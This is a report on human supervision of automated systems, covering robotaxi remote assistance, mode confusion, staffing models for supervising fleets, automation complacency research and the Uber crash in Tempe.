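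Remote driving and remote assistance have different staffing needs. A remote driver must watch one vehicle continuously over a good connection, whereas an assistant may answer one vehicle's request and then turn to the next.

Shi and colleagues distinguish assisting a vehicle from driving it by how the vehicle's software uses a person's input. They divide the software into sensing, planning and acting stages. The person is assisting if the vehicle uses their input only for sensing or planning, and driving if the input goes straight to the controllers or to the steering and brakes. The equipment on the person's desk does not determine the role, because software could treat a turn of a steering wheel as a hint about which side of an object to pass.

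Suppose a taxi stops in front of a dark patch on the road and sends a request to confirm that it is safe to drive over, and a person looks at the picture and clicks "yes". This is assistance under both SAE's definition and Shi and colleagues', since the taxi still chooses its path and speed and monitors other traffic. But if the patch is a hole, the click can be as dangerous as a turn of the wheel. Shi and colleagues warn that such an answer may make the vehicle ignore an object it had detected, and may take it outside its operational design domain, where its collision avoidance is no longer reliable. They therefore require the assistant to keep watching until the vehicle is back within its domain.

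When the taxi meets roadworks, the person might draw a path around them, which the taxi checks and may reject. This is assistance as long as the check works. SAE gives almost the same case as an example of assistance, and Shi and colleagues agree because the software can still verify the path, replan it or override it.

The operator's role is hard to classify when they draw a path that the taxi always follows. Read literally, Shi and colleagues' rule still makes this assistance, because the path enters at the planning stage and the software steers. However, their comparison of remote assistance and remote driving assumes that an assisted vehicle can override its assistant. SAE's definition is more useful here because it requires an assisted vehicle to do the whole driving task, including responding to other road users. If the taxi follows the path but brakes for a cyclist who crosses it,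 the operator's role can reasonably be called assistance. If it doesn't brake, only the operator can respond to the cyclist, so they are doing a remote driver's job with a very clumsy control. If they have turned to another vehicle, nobody is responding to other road users.

Letting the taxi reject the assistant's path may not help much. The taxi requested a path because its own sensing or planning had failed, and it will probably check the answer with the same sensors and software. Suppose it mistakes steam from a manhole for a wall. If it rejects every path that crosses a detected wall, it will stay where it is and the assistant cannot help. If the designers let the assistant's path override the detection, the taxi will move, but it may also accept a path through a real wall. The assistant may also draw paths less carefully, expecting the software to catch mistakes.

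The number of paths the software rejects in normal service doesn't show whether its check works, since a low number could mean careful assistants or an ineffective check. A better test is to deliberately send the software bad paths in a simulator. If it rejected 99 out of 100 paths through a parked van but only 12 out of 100 across an open trench, the check would be reliable for vans but not for trenches.

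### How roles change during one task

One person can move quickly between roles, as the example of the hospital's linen robot shows. A technician in a control room is supervising the robot as it travels along a basement corridor. The robot reaches a rubber cable cover laid across the floor, cannot classify it, stops and sends a picture.

The technician recognises the cover and marks it as safe to cross. At this point she is an assistant, since the robot plans the crossing and drives itself. One wheel then slides off the end of the cover and the robot stops again. She switches it to manual and reverses it with a joystick, which makes her an operator in Scholtz's terms and the equivalent of a remote driver. If manual mode turns off obstacle detection, the robot will no longer stop by itself for a visitor walking behind it, and the visitor depends on her to see them.

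Once the robot is clear, she stops it, checks that its position on the map is right, switches it to automatic, waits for the display to confirm the change, and watches it drive the first few metres. She is then its supervisor again. If the wheel is bent, she calls a mechanic instead and leaves the robot where it is.

The episode might take four minutes. The riskiest moment is probably the return to automatic control, because the technician considers the problem solved. If she lets go of the joystick before automatic control has resumed, nobody is controlling the robot. This hardly matters on a level floor, but on a ramp the robot could roll away. Scholtz notes that several people may interact with one robot at once, so a porter could also press its "continue" button while the technician is reversing it.

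### Mode confusion

Mode confusion occurs when a person believes a system is in one mode while it is in another, and so expects it to do something it won't. It arises easily where the same control has different effects in different modes, or where a mode changes as a side effect of another action. A small label on a display may be the only sign of the change.

A well-documented case is the crash of Asiana Airlines Flight 214, a Boeing 777, at San Francisco on 6 July 2013. The aircraft was too high on its approach, and the pilot flying selected an autopilot mode for changing altitude. The crew had already set a higher altitude in case they needed to abandon the landing, so the aircraft began to climb. The pilot disconnected the autopilot and pulled the thrust levers back to idle. This put the autothrottle, which normally manages engine power, into "hold" mode, in which it no longer controlled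 speed. He believed it would still keep the aircraft from flying too slowly. The speed fell to 103 knots, 34 below the target, and the aircraft hit a seawall short of the runway. Three of the 307 people on board died.

The display showed "hold" throughout, but the crew did not take it in. In its 2014 report, the US National Transportation Safety Board blamed their handling and monitoring of the approach. It also listed as contributing factors the complexity of the automation and inadequate explanations of it in Boeing's documentation and Asiana's training. Both findings are reasonable. The pilots should have watched their speed whatever the autothrottle was doing, but this mistake is more likely when two ordinary actions together switch off speed control and only a word on a display shows it.

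The linen robot could cause a milder form of the same confusion if the technician thinks its obstacle detection is on in manual mode. A designer can reduce the risk by giving the robot few modes, having it announce every mode change, and requiring the technician to confirm any change that removes a protection.

### Selection, training and handover

How much preparation a role needs depends mostly on how long the person has to act and whether anyone can choose who fills it.

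A car maker cannot select supervising drivers beyond requiring a licence, so it has to teach them what the feature does not do and make it obvious when the feature switches off. Fallback-ready users also need practice at taking over, preferably before the first real request. During a handover, the system should issue the request, keep driving while the user looks up and takes the wheel, and then confirm that the user has control.

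Employers should choose safety drivers who can stay attentive when almost nothing happens. These drivers need short turns at the wheel, practice with faults that an instructor introduces, and a briefing on every software change. At the end of a shift, they should tell the next driver about any odd behaviour by the vehicle.

Remote drivers need a driving licence and practice in driving by delayed video without feeling the vehicle move. Before taking control, they should check the connection and the camera views, and the vehicle should be stationary if possible. Remote assistants need less driving skill and more judgement in interpreting images. They have to know how the vehicle will act on each answer, and they must be free to reply that they can't tell. In August, AVSC (2026) published a voluntary best practice for training assistants, which covers qualification, assessment after training,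 recurrent and remedial training, interface design and operators' well-being. Shi and colleagues would add fatigue monitoring to the control room's safeguards, which seems at least as important for remote drivers as for assistants.

Scholtz describes a test that suits any of the monitoring roles. The trainer freezes a simulation, blanks the screen and asks the person being tested what is around the vehicle, what the other vehicles are doing and what will probably happen next. The questions must cover things the person needs to know, such as whether a car is close on the left, but usually not how many cars are in view.

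Dispatchers need a checklist, a good knowledge of the operational design domain and the authority to keep a vehicle in the depot when snow is expected. A robot's supervisor needs to know who can fix what. Its operator needs supervised practice in each mode, and its mechanic needs a lock that prevents anyone from restarting it during a repair. When any of them hands the robot to a colleague, the two should agree aloud who has control and which mode the robot is in. Scholtz (2003), in *Theory and Evaluation of Human Robot Interactions*, observed that most ways of interacting with robots had been developed by robotics experts for other robotics experts. Those methods are unsuitable for peers such as the hospital's porters, who may get only ten minutes' instruction.

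Nobody can select or train bystanders. A hospital visitor who encounters a robot has no display and doesn't know its modes, so the robot has to slow down early and show which way it will turn.

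## How many machines one person can supervise

One person can supervise several machines if each needs help only occasionally. The usual estimate of how many is based on how long a machine can operate alone and how long the person takes to help it. This estimate tends to be too high because machines sometimes need help at the same time, and the person doesn't always notice when one needs help.

### Neglect time and interaction time

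Olsen and Goodrich, in *Metrics for Evaluating Human-Robot Interactions*, call the number of robots that one person can operate at once the fan-out. Neglect time is how long a robot keeps working acceptably after the person turns away from it. Interaction time is how long the person then needs to get it working properly again. The estimate is:

Fan-out = neglect time ÷ interaction time + 1

If a robot can work alone for 10 minutes and then needs 30 seconds of a technician's attention, she can attend to 20 other robots for 30 seconds each before the first one needs her again. She can therefore supervise 21 robots, a number called the fan-out.

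Neglect time depends on the surroundings and on what level of performance counts as acceptable. Olsen and Goodrich imagine a robot that travels in a given direction until it meets a tree or a rock. More obstacles would shorten its neglect time. Slowing the robot down would lengthen its neglect time, but the robot would take longer to get anywhere, so a high fan-out is not good in itself. Trust also affects neglect time, because people who doubt a robot's abilities intervene earlier than necessary.

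Interaction time is harder to measure, since most of it is thinking. The technician has to choose which robot to help, understand its situation, plan what it should do and turn the plan into commands. Choosing and understanding both take longer when there are more robots, so a designer who times the technician with only one robot and uses that time in the formula will overestimate fan-out. Olsen and Goodrich suspect that the effort of understanding each new situation limits fan-out more than anything else, however capable the robots are.

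They suggest instead giving a person more robots than anyone could use, counting how many are working acceptably at a typical moment, and calculating the interaction time from that number. If an average of six robots are working and the neglect time is 10 minutes, the interaction time must be 10 ÷ (6 − 1), or 2 minutes, even if the person touches the controls for only 30 seconds of that time.

### Waiting and noticing late

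While the technician helps one robot, another may stop and wait its turn, and a third may stop without her noticing. Cummings and Mitchell (2008), in *Predicting Controller Capacity in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs*, add both delays to the interaction time:

Fan-out = neglect time ÷ (interaction time + wait in the queue + wait until noticed) + 1

If the robots in the example typically wait 30 seconds in the queue and another 60 seconds before the technician notices them, the fan-out falls from 21 to 6. The 60-second delay comes from a loss of situation awareness. After noticing a robot, she also needs time to understand its situation again. Cummings and Mitchell count this time as part of the interaction time because they could not measure it separately.

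Waiting time arguably should count against the number of robots a technician can supervise, because a waiting robot does its job badly or not at all, and an employer presumably wants to know how many robots will be working. This is open to question, since a waiting robot takes up none of the technician's attention. Cummings and Mitchell present the result as an upper limit and do not claim it predicts the exact number. Waits also depend on the number of machines, so waits measured with four machines are a poor guide to waits with twenty.

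In a test of the idea, 12 people, most of them with military or flying experience, each supervised four simulated aircraft attacking air defences. Every participant did two half-hour sessions, one with 7 events that called for a change of plan and one with 13. Three people used each of four versions of a planning display, which ranged from a table of times to software that armed and fired weapons unless the operator vetoed it within 30 seconds.

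Operators spent an average of 81.5 seconds on each interaction. Aircraft waited an average of 35 seconds in the queue, but almost four and a half minutes to be noticed. Including the waits reduced the estimated capacity in the busier session by between 36% and 67%, depending on the display. The reduction was smallest for the version with the veto, so operators overlooked aircraft even when software did most of the work. Another version marked busy periods ahead and suggested ways to relieve them, but its users became so absorbed in improving the schedule that they neglected the aircraft. Three people used each display, so the percentages could easily differ in another group, as Cummings and Mitchell acknowledge. Still, the unnoticed waits were so much longer than the others that designers should take them seriously.

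### Experiments with more machines

In the simulations that Cummings and Mitchell reviewed, operators controlled 1 to 12 aircraft or 1 to 8 ground vehicles. *FleetScape* (Xu, Garcia and colleagues, 2026) tested six experienced drone pilots as they supervised 5, 10 and 15 simulated drones inspecting buildings. The pilots wore a headset that showed the buildings and drones as a three-dimensional miniature, and they could fly one drone by hand while the others continued on their own. Three times in each seven-minute session, the experimenter gave them a freeze test like the one Scholtz describes, with questions about the drones and the progress of the inspection.

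| Drones | Awareness of the drones' status (out of 1) | Workload (out of 10) | Inspection points covered per drone | Points covered by the fleet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.86 | 4.2 | 39.6 | 198 |
| 10 | 0.63 | 5.8 | 38.2 | 382 |
| 15 | 0.61 | 6.3 | 32.1 | 482 |

The pilots' situation awareness fell sharply between five and ten drones, but output per drone hardly changed, so output alone would not reveal the problem. Output per drone was lower at fifteen, but this may have little to do with the pilots, because the buildings had only 532 inspection points and the fleet was running out of work. Olsen and Goodrich call this task saturation. Xu and colleagues conclude that pilots can supervise 5 to 10 drones while maintaining situation awareness. Their figures support five better than ten, although the scores of six people vary too much to settle the question.

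With five drones, the pilots had time to change routes and improve the inspection, whereas with fifteen most of them left the drones alone and dealt with alerts. One licensed pilot said that five would be comfortable, ten would be "pushing it", and he would supervise fifteen only in a simulator. A pilot without a licence preferred fifteen because they covered the most ground. *Advising Agent for Supporting Human-Multi-Drone Team Collaboration* (2025) asked operators how many drones a person could manage well with and without a software adviser. The differences between the pilots are a reason to treat such answers with caution, because the answers measure confidence, which may not match performance.

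The largest number comes from field studies for DARPA, the US defence research agency, in which one person supervised 100 robots of different types. *GURU* (2026), which summarises these studies, reports that the person's workload repeatedly crossed the overload threshold. The figure is not comparable with a fan-out of 100, because the fan-out estimate assumes independent robots that each need individual attention. In a swarm, the person sets objectives and limits and handles exceptions, while the robots coordinate their own movements. Two of Xu and colleagues' pilots similarly wanted drones grouped by building so that they could supervise one group at a time. Under civil rules in the United States, a person may pilot only one small drone at a time without a waiver.

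### A queue of requests

Remote assistants usually wait for vehicles to call them, and several assistants share the calls. Call centres also share calls among agents, and their planners often estimate how many agents they need with Erlang C, a formula based on A. K. Erlang's work on telephone exchanges. It assumes that requests arrive at random at a steady average rate, handling times follow an exponential distribution (many short, a few long), any free agent can take any request, and nobody gives up waiting.

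Suppose each of 22 vehicles drives alone for 10 minutes between requests, and each request takes an agent 1 minute on average. The fleet then sends 2 requests a minute. The fan-out estimate of 11 vehicles per agent implies that two agents are enough, but they could keep up only if they never paused and the requests arrived at perfectly even intervals. With random arrivals, the formula gives a queue that grows without limit.

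With three agents, the chances that none, one, two or all three are busy are in the ratio 1:2:2:4. All three are busy 4/9 of the time, so 44% of requests have to wait. The mean wait, including requests answered immediately, is 27 seconds. Adding a fourth agent reduces the share of requests that wait to 17% and the mean wait to about 5 seconds.

| Requests a minute | Agents | Share of time each agent is busy | Requests that wait | Mean wait |
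|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 3 | 67% | 44% | 27 seconds |
| 2 | 4 | 50% | 17% | 5 seconds |
| 10 | 4 | 100% | Nearly all | Keeps growing |
| 10 | 11 | 91% | 68% | 41 seconds |
| 10 | 13 | 77% | 29% | 6 seconds |

Cummings and Mitchell cite several studies in which operators performed significantly worse when they were busy more than 70% of the time. With three agents on duty, each would already be close to that level. A fourth may therefore be justified, even though four agents would each be idle half the time, which may look wasteful when demand is low.

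If one event multiplies the requests by five, 10 arrive each minute and four agents finish only 4, so they cannot catch up while the event lasts. After half an hour, 180 requests are waiting and a new one will wait about 45 minutes. Once demand returns to normal, the agents will need another hour and a half to clear the backlog. In practice a stopped vehicle sends no further requests, so the queue can grow only until the whole fleet has stopped.

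### The San Francisco power cut

On 20 December 2025, a substation fire cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco, and many traffic lights went dark. Waymo's driverless taxis in the affected area all faced the same problem.

Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) explains that the company's vehicles treat a dark signal as a four-way stop but "may occasionally request a confirmation check" from a person. They crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, but the power cut produced a "concentrated spike" in requests and a backlog, and the slow responses added to the congestion. Reuters' *Blackout exposes robotaxi emergency gaps* (2025) attributes the same explanation to Waymo and quotes Missy Cummings, the co-author of the capacity study, who wants federal rules requiring backup remote operations for catastrophic failures.

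Axios' *Waymo stays mum on stalled robotaxi numbers and blackout timeline* (2026) states that Waymo programmed the vehicles to ask for confirmation at dark traffic lights, but omits the word "occasionally". This omission matters because a request at every crossing would have meant more than 7,000 requests.

Waymo (2026) gave the California Public Utilities Commission more detail in January. Some signals had failed by noon, but the vehicles handled this until about 5 pm, when requests began to far exceed their usual volume. Waymo suspended the service at about 5:55 pm. Between noon and 11 pm, 829 of its vehicles were in the affected area at some point, and they made 1,593 stops of two minutes or longer. After over 96% of these stops, the vehicle drove on by itself. After the rest, staff or others had to retrieve it. Waymo pointed out that ordinary traffic caused some of the stops, so the total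 does not show how many vehicles were waiting for an assistant. Its answer did not include the number of requests or the response times, which an outsider would need in order to check whether more agents could have prevented the backlog.

Callers to the telephone line for emergency services also had to wait. According to The Voice of San Francisco, the city's emergency management director told a hearing that her department called the line 31 times and that one employee spent 53 minutes on hold. She also said that city responders had to move many stalled vehicles. In its filing, Waymo mentions only two that it knew of.

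Some taxis also blocked other taxis, according to a commentary published by Stanford's Center for Internet and Society. An assistant who answers the second car in a line can't get it moving until someone frees the first. Both the fan-out estimate and Erlang C treat machines as independent, so they underestimate the delay in such a jam.

Waymo's remedy is mainly to reduce the number of questions its vehicles send to remote staff. It can now send all vehicles in an area a message that the power is out, so that they "don't even need to reach out to remote assistance" at dark signals, a manager said in ABC7 News' *San Francisco leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during December power outage* (2026). An alert also warns staff when such requests suddenly increase. The message should work in the next power cut, probably better than hiring five times as many assistants would. But it removes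 a human check, so safety depends on how well the vehicles judge dark intersections on their own. An earthquake could also lead vehicles to send questions for which nobody has prepared a message.

### Machines that can wait and machines that cannot

A late answer from the operator only delays a warehouse robot in an empty aisle or a taxi at the kerb, but a taxi stopped in the middle of an intersection makes everyone else wait, including ambulances. Xu and colleagues' drones held their position or flew home when they met a critical problem, which works as long as the battery lasts. A fixed-wing aeroplane cannot stop in the air, but it can circle while it has fuel. Cummings and Mitchell mention underwater vehicles that have to surface to communicate, for which waiting can be extremely hazardous.

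A staffing level that suits one fleet can be wrong for another, because fleets differ in how long their machines can safely wait for help. If the four agents receive 2 requests a minute and the machines can wait two minutes, about one request in 300 will exceed the limit, or one every two and a half hours. If the machines can wait only ten seconds, 12% will exceed it, or about 15 an hour. The mean wait is 5 seconds in both cases, so a company that reports only the mean reveals little about the danger.

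Eight agents would reduce failures at the ten-second limit to about one every 20 hours, but each agent would be idle three-quarters of the time, and a fivefold surge would still overwhelm them. Adding people is therefore a poor safeguard for machines that cannot wait. These machines need a fallback that works without a person's answer. Designers have to test it with the whole fleet at once, because fifteen drones that fly home at the same time all need somewhere to land. Without such a fallback, each machine needs a person ready to act immediately, so one person can supervise only about one machine.

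## Whether a person who can intervene makes a system safe

When a machine has no reliable fallback of its own, its owner usually puts a person in the driver's seat, on the bridge or in front of a screen, and gives them a way to stop it. This is reassuring because the machine can then do harm only if it makes a mistake and the person fails to intervene.

The person prevents harm only if five premises are all true when the danger arises:

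1. The person notices that they need to act.
2. They understand the situation well enough to choose an action.
3. Enough time remains for that action to work.
4. They have the authority to act, and controls that work.
5. What they do is better than what the machine would have done.

If each of the five premises holds 90% of the time, independently of the others, then all five hold together 59% of the time (0.9⁵). For the person to prevent harm in 90% of dangerous events, each premise would have to hold about 98% of the time.

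The premises are not independent, since a technician who has fallen asleep neither notices a robot's mistake nor understands it. If the five failures always happened together, the person would succeed 90% of the time, and if no two ever did, only 50%. The figure of 59% is an illustration, not an estimate for a real system.

Even 59% would be useful, because a robot that would otherwise injure ten people a year would injure about four. The person makes the robot safer, but perhaps not safe enough, especially if its owner accepted a worse robot because somebody would be watching it.

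### Noticing

During the Second World War, British radar operators searching for submarines seemed to miss more echoes the longer they watched. The psychologist Norman Mackworth reproduced the problem with a clock-like dial whose pointer moved one step every second and occasionally jumped two. People watched it for two hours and had to report the double jumps, which occurred 12 times every half-hour. They missed about 16% in the first half-hour, 26% in the second and 28% in the last. This decline, called the vigilance decrement, largely disappeared when people alternated half an hour of watching with half an hour of rest, or when an experimenter told them each time whether they had caught the jump.

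Few jobs are as dull as watching Mackworth's dial. Peter Hancock argued in 2013 that psychologists partly create the vigilance decrement themselves by giving people a meaningless task and no choice about doing it. That is a good reason not to apply Mackworth's percentages to a ship's bridge, but a safety driver who repeats the same route every night has a job much like Mackworth's experiment.

Giving the person other work doesn't stop them from missing the system's failures. In *Performance Consequences of Automation-Induced "Complacency"* (1993), Raja Parasuraman, Robert Molloy and Indramani Singh had 24 people do three tasks at once in a simplified flight simulation. Participants steered and managed fuel by hand while an automatic system dealt with engine faults, and they had to step in when it missed one. Participants whose system had constant reliability detected about 33% of its failures,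 while those whose system alternated between high and low reliability every ten minutes detected about 82%. In a second experiment, people who had only the engines to watch caught nearly all the failures.

Researchers call this lapse complacency, meaning that a person monitors a machine less than its actual reliability warrants. Neville Moray objected that missing a failure doesn't prove complacency. Someone with three tasks should look least often at the one that least often needs attention, and will miss some failures even with a perfect strategy. His objection matters for deciding whether the operator is to blame, but a missed failure can still injure someone in the robot's path.

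People can find it harder to notice a machine's mistakes when the machine becomes more reliable. Suppose a warehouse robot makes 100 dangerous mistakes a year and its technician catches 82, so 18 get through. An update makes the robot more reliable, the technician gets used to seeing nothing go wrong, and the detection rate falls to 33%. The update must then cut the mistakes from 100 to 27 just to keep the number that get through at 18. These detection rates come from a different comparison, but the calculation shows why an owner can't assume that the technician will perform as well after an upgrade.

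Evidence from ordinary cars is less consistent. In *Effect of Partially Automated Driving on Mental Workload*, Vasta and Biondi (2025) discuss research on systems that steer and control speed while the driver supervises. Some studies found that drivers looked away from the road much more with the system on, but others did not. Findings on workload also differ, with some studies showing about the same load as in manual driving. Road type, driver experience and system reliability may all matter, so a designer should measure the attention of the actual users.

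### Understanding

An operator can notice an alarm immediately and still not know what to do. In *The Out-of-the-Loop Performance Problem and Level of Control in Automation* (1995), Mica Endsley and Esin Kiris had participants make navigation decisions with an expert system at five levels of support, from none to full automation. The system then failed, and participants had to decide alone. Those who had worked with more automation took longer to decide and understood the situation less well. Endsley and Kiris attributed this partly to the change from actively working through information to passively receiving it.

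A ship's officer who has let software plot the traffic may have to work out what its symbols mean after the alarm sounds. This is an example of the out-of-the-loop problem.

Onnasch and colleagues combined 18 experiments in 2014 and found that more automation tended to go with better performance in routine work but worse performance after the automation had failed. They ranked the conditions in each experiment by degree of automation and by performance, then calculated a rank correlation, which is +1 if more automation always goes with better performance and −1 if it always goes with worse. The average correlation was +0.51 for routine work and −0.34 for work after a failure. For experiments in which automation moved from analysing information to selecting actions, the two figures were +0.68 and −0.90.

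The last figure is dramatic, but it comes from only two experiments. Only nine of the 18 measured performance after a failure. Five of those found that more automation made performance worse, three found little or no effect, and one found an improvement. Most participants across the 18 experiments were students. The correlations give the direction of an effect but not its size, so a designer can't use them to work out whether an officer would need two extra seconds or two extra minutes.

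One of the exceptions is Endsley's own study with David Kaber, *Level of automation effects on performance, situation awareness and workload* (1999), which tested 30 people in a control task. People recovered less well from a failure when the computer had been carrying out the actions. Yet they had higher situation awareness and a lower workload when the computer chose among the options. Relieving people of a decision can apparently leave them more attention for their surroundings. Jamieson and Skraaning, whose own results did not show the predicted trade-off, go further and regard complex systems as different in kind from simple ones and essentially unpredictable.

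Automation often seems to make people slower to understand a failure, particularly when it also carries out the actions, but how much slower probably depends on the job.

### Having enough time

Of these premises, road researchers have most thoroughly tested the one about how long people need to take over. Zhang, de Winter and colleagues (2019), in *Determinants of take-over time from automated driving*, combined results from 129 experiments involving 4,556 participants. They defined takeover time as the interval between a request or critical event and the driver's first braking, steering or button press. The average was 2.72 seconds, but averages for particular conditions ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds. Drivers were quickest when they only had to brake at an obvious signal and slowest when a 60-second countdown let them take longer.

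Zhang and colleagues also estimated how much each circumstance contributes. In their baseline case, a system at SAE Level 3 or above makes an urgent request with a sound. The driver is looking away from the road at something they are not holding, and there is no other traffic to consider. The distances in the table are for a speed of 20 metres per second (about 45 miles per hour).

| Situation | Estimated mean takeover time | Distance travelled |
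|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 2.15 seconds | 43 metres |
| Driver is holding a device | 2.71 seconds | 54 metres |
| Request has no sound | 2.66 seconds | 53 metres |
| Driver must consider other traffic | 2.58 seconds | 52 metres |
| Driver has no visual task | 1.95 seconds | 39 metres |
| Request also vibrates | 1.80 seconds | 36 metres |
| Little urgency | 3.43 seconds | 69 metres |

A long takeover time isn't necessarily bad. Drivers who have time to spare check their mirrors and adjust their position before taking the wheel, and a quick response may be a panicked one. Zhang and colleagues measured only how quickly drivers took over, and they note that in some experiments, drivers with little time braked and steered quickly but dangerously.

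The average takeover times are probably too short for a real first emergency. Drivers were about a second faster the second time they took over, and 92 of the 129 studies tested the same people under several conditions. Only five studies used a real car. The averages also usually left out drivers who never responded, although they are the ones who would have crashed. Zhang and colleagues therefore warn against using the results to decide how many seconds are safe. Crashes come from the slowest responses, such as those of a sleeping driver, which are hard to infer from an average.

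A ship's officer usually has more time to intervene than a driver does. An officer twelve minutes from a collision can spend one minute looking out of the window, so a duty to be ready to take over at all times is more realistic in this respect on a ship than in a car. But staying attentive is harder for the officer, because the watch lasts for hours.

### Having the authority and the means

Being able to switch off an automatic system did not save the crew of Ethiopian Airlines Flight 302. On 10 March 2019, a faulty sensor caused software on their Boeing 737 MAX to push the nose down repeatedly. The crew stopped the software by switching off the electric motor it used, as Boeing's procedure required. They then had to raise the nose by turning a wheel by hand, but the aircraft was flying too fast for them to move it. They turned the motor back on, the software pushed the nose down again,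 and all 157 people on board died.

Boeing had published a procedure and the switch worked, but the procedure also depended on a second control, which became too heavy just when the crew needed it. Testing the switch alone on the ground would not have revealed this.

An operator can also have the authority to intervene but be discouraged from using it. For example, a warehouse technician may have a stop button and a manager who complains about every stop. If each press stops production for an hour and most turn out to be unnecessary, the technician will learn to wait until they are certain, which may be too late. An employer can check for this by looking at what happened to the last few people who stopped the machine unnecessarily.

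### Acting better than the machine

Bainbridge's *Ironies of Automation* explains why operators may be poorly prepared to intervene. Physical skills fade without practice, and an operator who rarely controls a process also loses the detailed knowledge needed to manage it. Yet operators usually have to take over when something unusual is wrong, so they need more skill than an ordinary operator but are likely to have less. Bainbridge adds that a person cannot easily check the decisions of a computer that was installed because it decides better or faster than people do.

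Evidence from aviation suggests that automation erodes operators' mental skills more than their manual ones. Stephen Casner and colleagues (2014), in *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit*, had 16 airline pilots fly a Boeing 747 simulator with varying amounts of automation. The pilots' instrument scanning and hand control were somewhat rusty but mostly intact. They had more trouble keeping track of their position without a map display, working out what to do next and recognising instrument failures, which are the mental skills an overseer relies on.

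*Endoscopist Deskilling Risk after Exposure to Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy* (Budzyń and colleagues, 2025) reports on four Polish centres that introduced software to point out possible growths. Before this, doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, in 28.4% of colonoscopies. After they had become used to the software, the rate was 22.4% in colonoscopies they did without it. This looks like a loss of skill within months, but the researchers didn't assign doctors or patients at random, so a change in the patients or in the doctors' workload could account for some of the difference.

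People sometimes make matters worse by intervening. In 2009, ice blocked the airspeed sensors of Air France Flight 447 over the Atlantic, and the autopilot disconnected. The aircraft was still flying level and could have continued at roughly the same attitude and engine power until the sensors cleared. Instead, the pilot at the controls pulled the nose up, and the aircraft stalled. The crew did not recover it, and all 228 people on board died.

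People also often correct machines successfully, as when a remote assistant recognises that an apparent obstacle is an empty bag. Accident records overrepresent failures because they leave out these corrections. But a count of successful corrections isn't sufficient evidence either, because the system's owner also needs to know how often people override a machine that was right.

### The crash in Tempe

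On 18 March 2018, a Volvo SUV that Uber was using to test its automated driving software hit and killed Elaine Herzberg in Tempe, Arizona. She was pushing a bicycle across a road at night, away from any crosswalk. A safety driver was behind the wheel. The NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) reconstructs the last seconds from the vehicle's data and cameras.

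| Seconds before impact | Automated system | Safety driver |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | Driving at about 44 mph | Looks down towards her phone |
| 5.6 | Detects Herzberg by radar and classifies her as a vehicle | Looking down |
| 5.2 to 2.7 | Alternates between "vehicle" and "other", predicting that she will stay still or continue along the next lane | Looking down |
| 2.6 | Classifies her as a bicycle, still outside its path | Looking down |
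| 1.5 | Plans to steer around an unknown object partly in its lane | Looking down |
| 1.2 | Recognises an emergency and suppresses braking for one second | Looks up at about 1 second |
| 0.2 | Sounds an alarm and plans a gradual slowdown | Looking at the road |
| 0.02 | Disengages | Turns the wheel |

The vehicle hit Herzberg at 39 miles per hour, and the driver braked 0.7 seconds later.

The software never classified Herzberg as a pedestrian, because Uber's engineers had not allowed for people crossing away from a crosswalk. Each time the classification changed, the software also discarded the record of her earlier movement, so it kept treating a person walking steadily across the road as an object that had just appeared. Uber had added the one-second suppression deliberately, because it worried that false alarms would cause violent braking. During that second, the system checked the hazard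 and the driver, who received no alert, had a chance to take over. If full automatic braking could not prevent a collision, the software would not use it to reduce the impact.

The assumption that the driver would notice a problem failed most clearly. Her phone records show that she was streaming a television programme. She looked down towards the phone for 34% of the time the vehicle was moving, and did so 23 times in the almost three minutes before the crash. She had driven the route 73 times in automated mode. Uber had stopped putting a second employee in the vehicle, and it rarely checked the recordings from the camera pointed at the driver.

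Even a driver watching the road would have had trouble understanding what the car was going to do. The tablet on the dashboard displayed the route and the vehicle's movement, but not the system's changing classifications. An attentive driver would have seen a woman with a bicycle without knowing that the car had no plan to brake for her. Uber also expected drivers to wait and intervene only if a collision was truly imminent.

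There was probably enough time to stop the vehicle, though not much. Local police estimated that it could brake at an average of 0.92 g, so it would have needed about 21 metres to stop from 44 miles per hour. At that speed it covered 21 metres in 1.1 seconds, so braking had to begin at least that long before the impact. A driver who took the average of 2.72 seconds to react would have had to start reacting 3.8 seconds before the impact. One with hands and feet ready, as Uber required, could have started later. The alarm came too late to help because it left only 0.2 seconds, and even the fastest group in the experiments that Zhang and colleagues combined needed an average of 0.69.

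The driver had the authority to intervene and could have disengaged the software by pressing the brake, turning the wheel or pushing down a red knob. Almost any hard braking would have been better than what the software did. The NTSB concluded that an attentive driver would probably have had time to avoid the crash or make it less severe.

The NTSB called the driver's long distraction "a typical effect of automation complacency". Human backup might work as long as the human does the job, but Uber had made its vehicle depend on the driver staying attentive, which was the assumption there was already most reason to doubt. It then removed the colleague who might have objected to the driver's phone use.

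### Blame and the moral crumple zone

The NTSB named the driver's failure to monitor the road as the probable cause of the crash. The contributing factors it listed were Uber's poor risk assessment, ineffective oversight of drivers and lack of measures against complacency, as well as Herzberg's crossing and Arizona's insufficient oversight of testing. The agency investigates causes and doesn't assign legal blame.

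The legal outcome was more one-sided. In March 2019, an Arizona county prosecutor announced that there was no basis for holding Uber criminally liable. A grand jury indicted the safety driver for negligent homicide in 2020. She pleaded guilty to the lesser charge of endangerment in July 2023, and the judge sentenced her to three years of supervised probation.

Such people may serve as what the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish calls "moral crumple zones." *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019) compares them to the part of a car that is designed to collapse in a crash to protect the people inside. When an accident happens, the blame falls on the nearest human operator, who had only limited control, and this protects the technology and its makers. Elish's cases include Air France 447 and the 1979 nuclear accident at Three Mile Island.

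The safety driver in Tempe fits this description only partly. She had effective control of the car and was watching a programme instead of the road, so it is reasonable to blame her for a serious lapse. But other people chose to suppress braking, design the system without accounting for jaywalkers, switch off the Volvo's own emergency braking and have her work alone. Those choices would have been just as dangerous with another tired or bored person in the seat. The employee in the closed room with a stop button fits the description much more closely.

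Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven propose a test that doesn't start from the person at the controls. Their *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (2018) grew out of the debate about autonomous weapons, in which many governments agreed that people should keep "meaningful human control" without agreeing what it was. They set two conditions:

- Tracking: the whole system, including its people, responds to the relevant moral reasons and to the facts that matter for them. A car should slow down because somebody is crossing, whether or not there is a crosswalk.
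- Tracing: at least one person involved in designing or operating the system understands what it can do and accepts that others may rightly hold them responsible for its effects.

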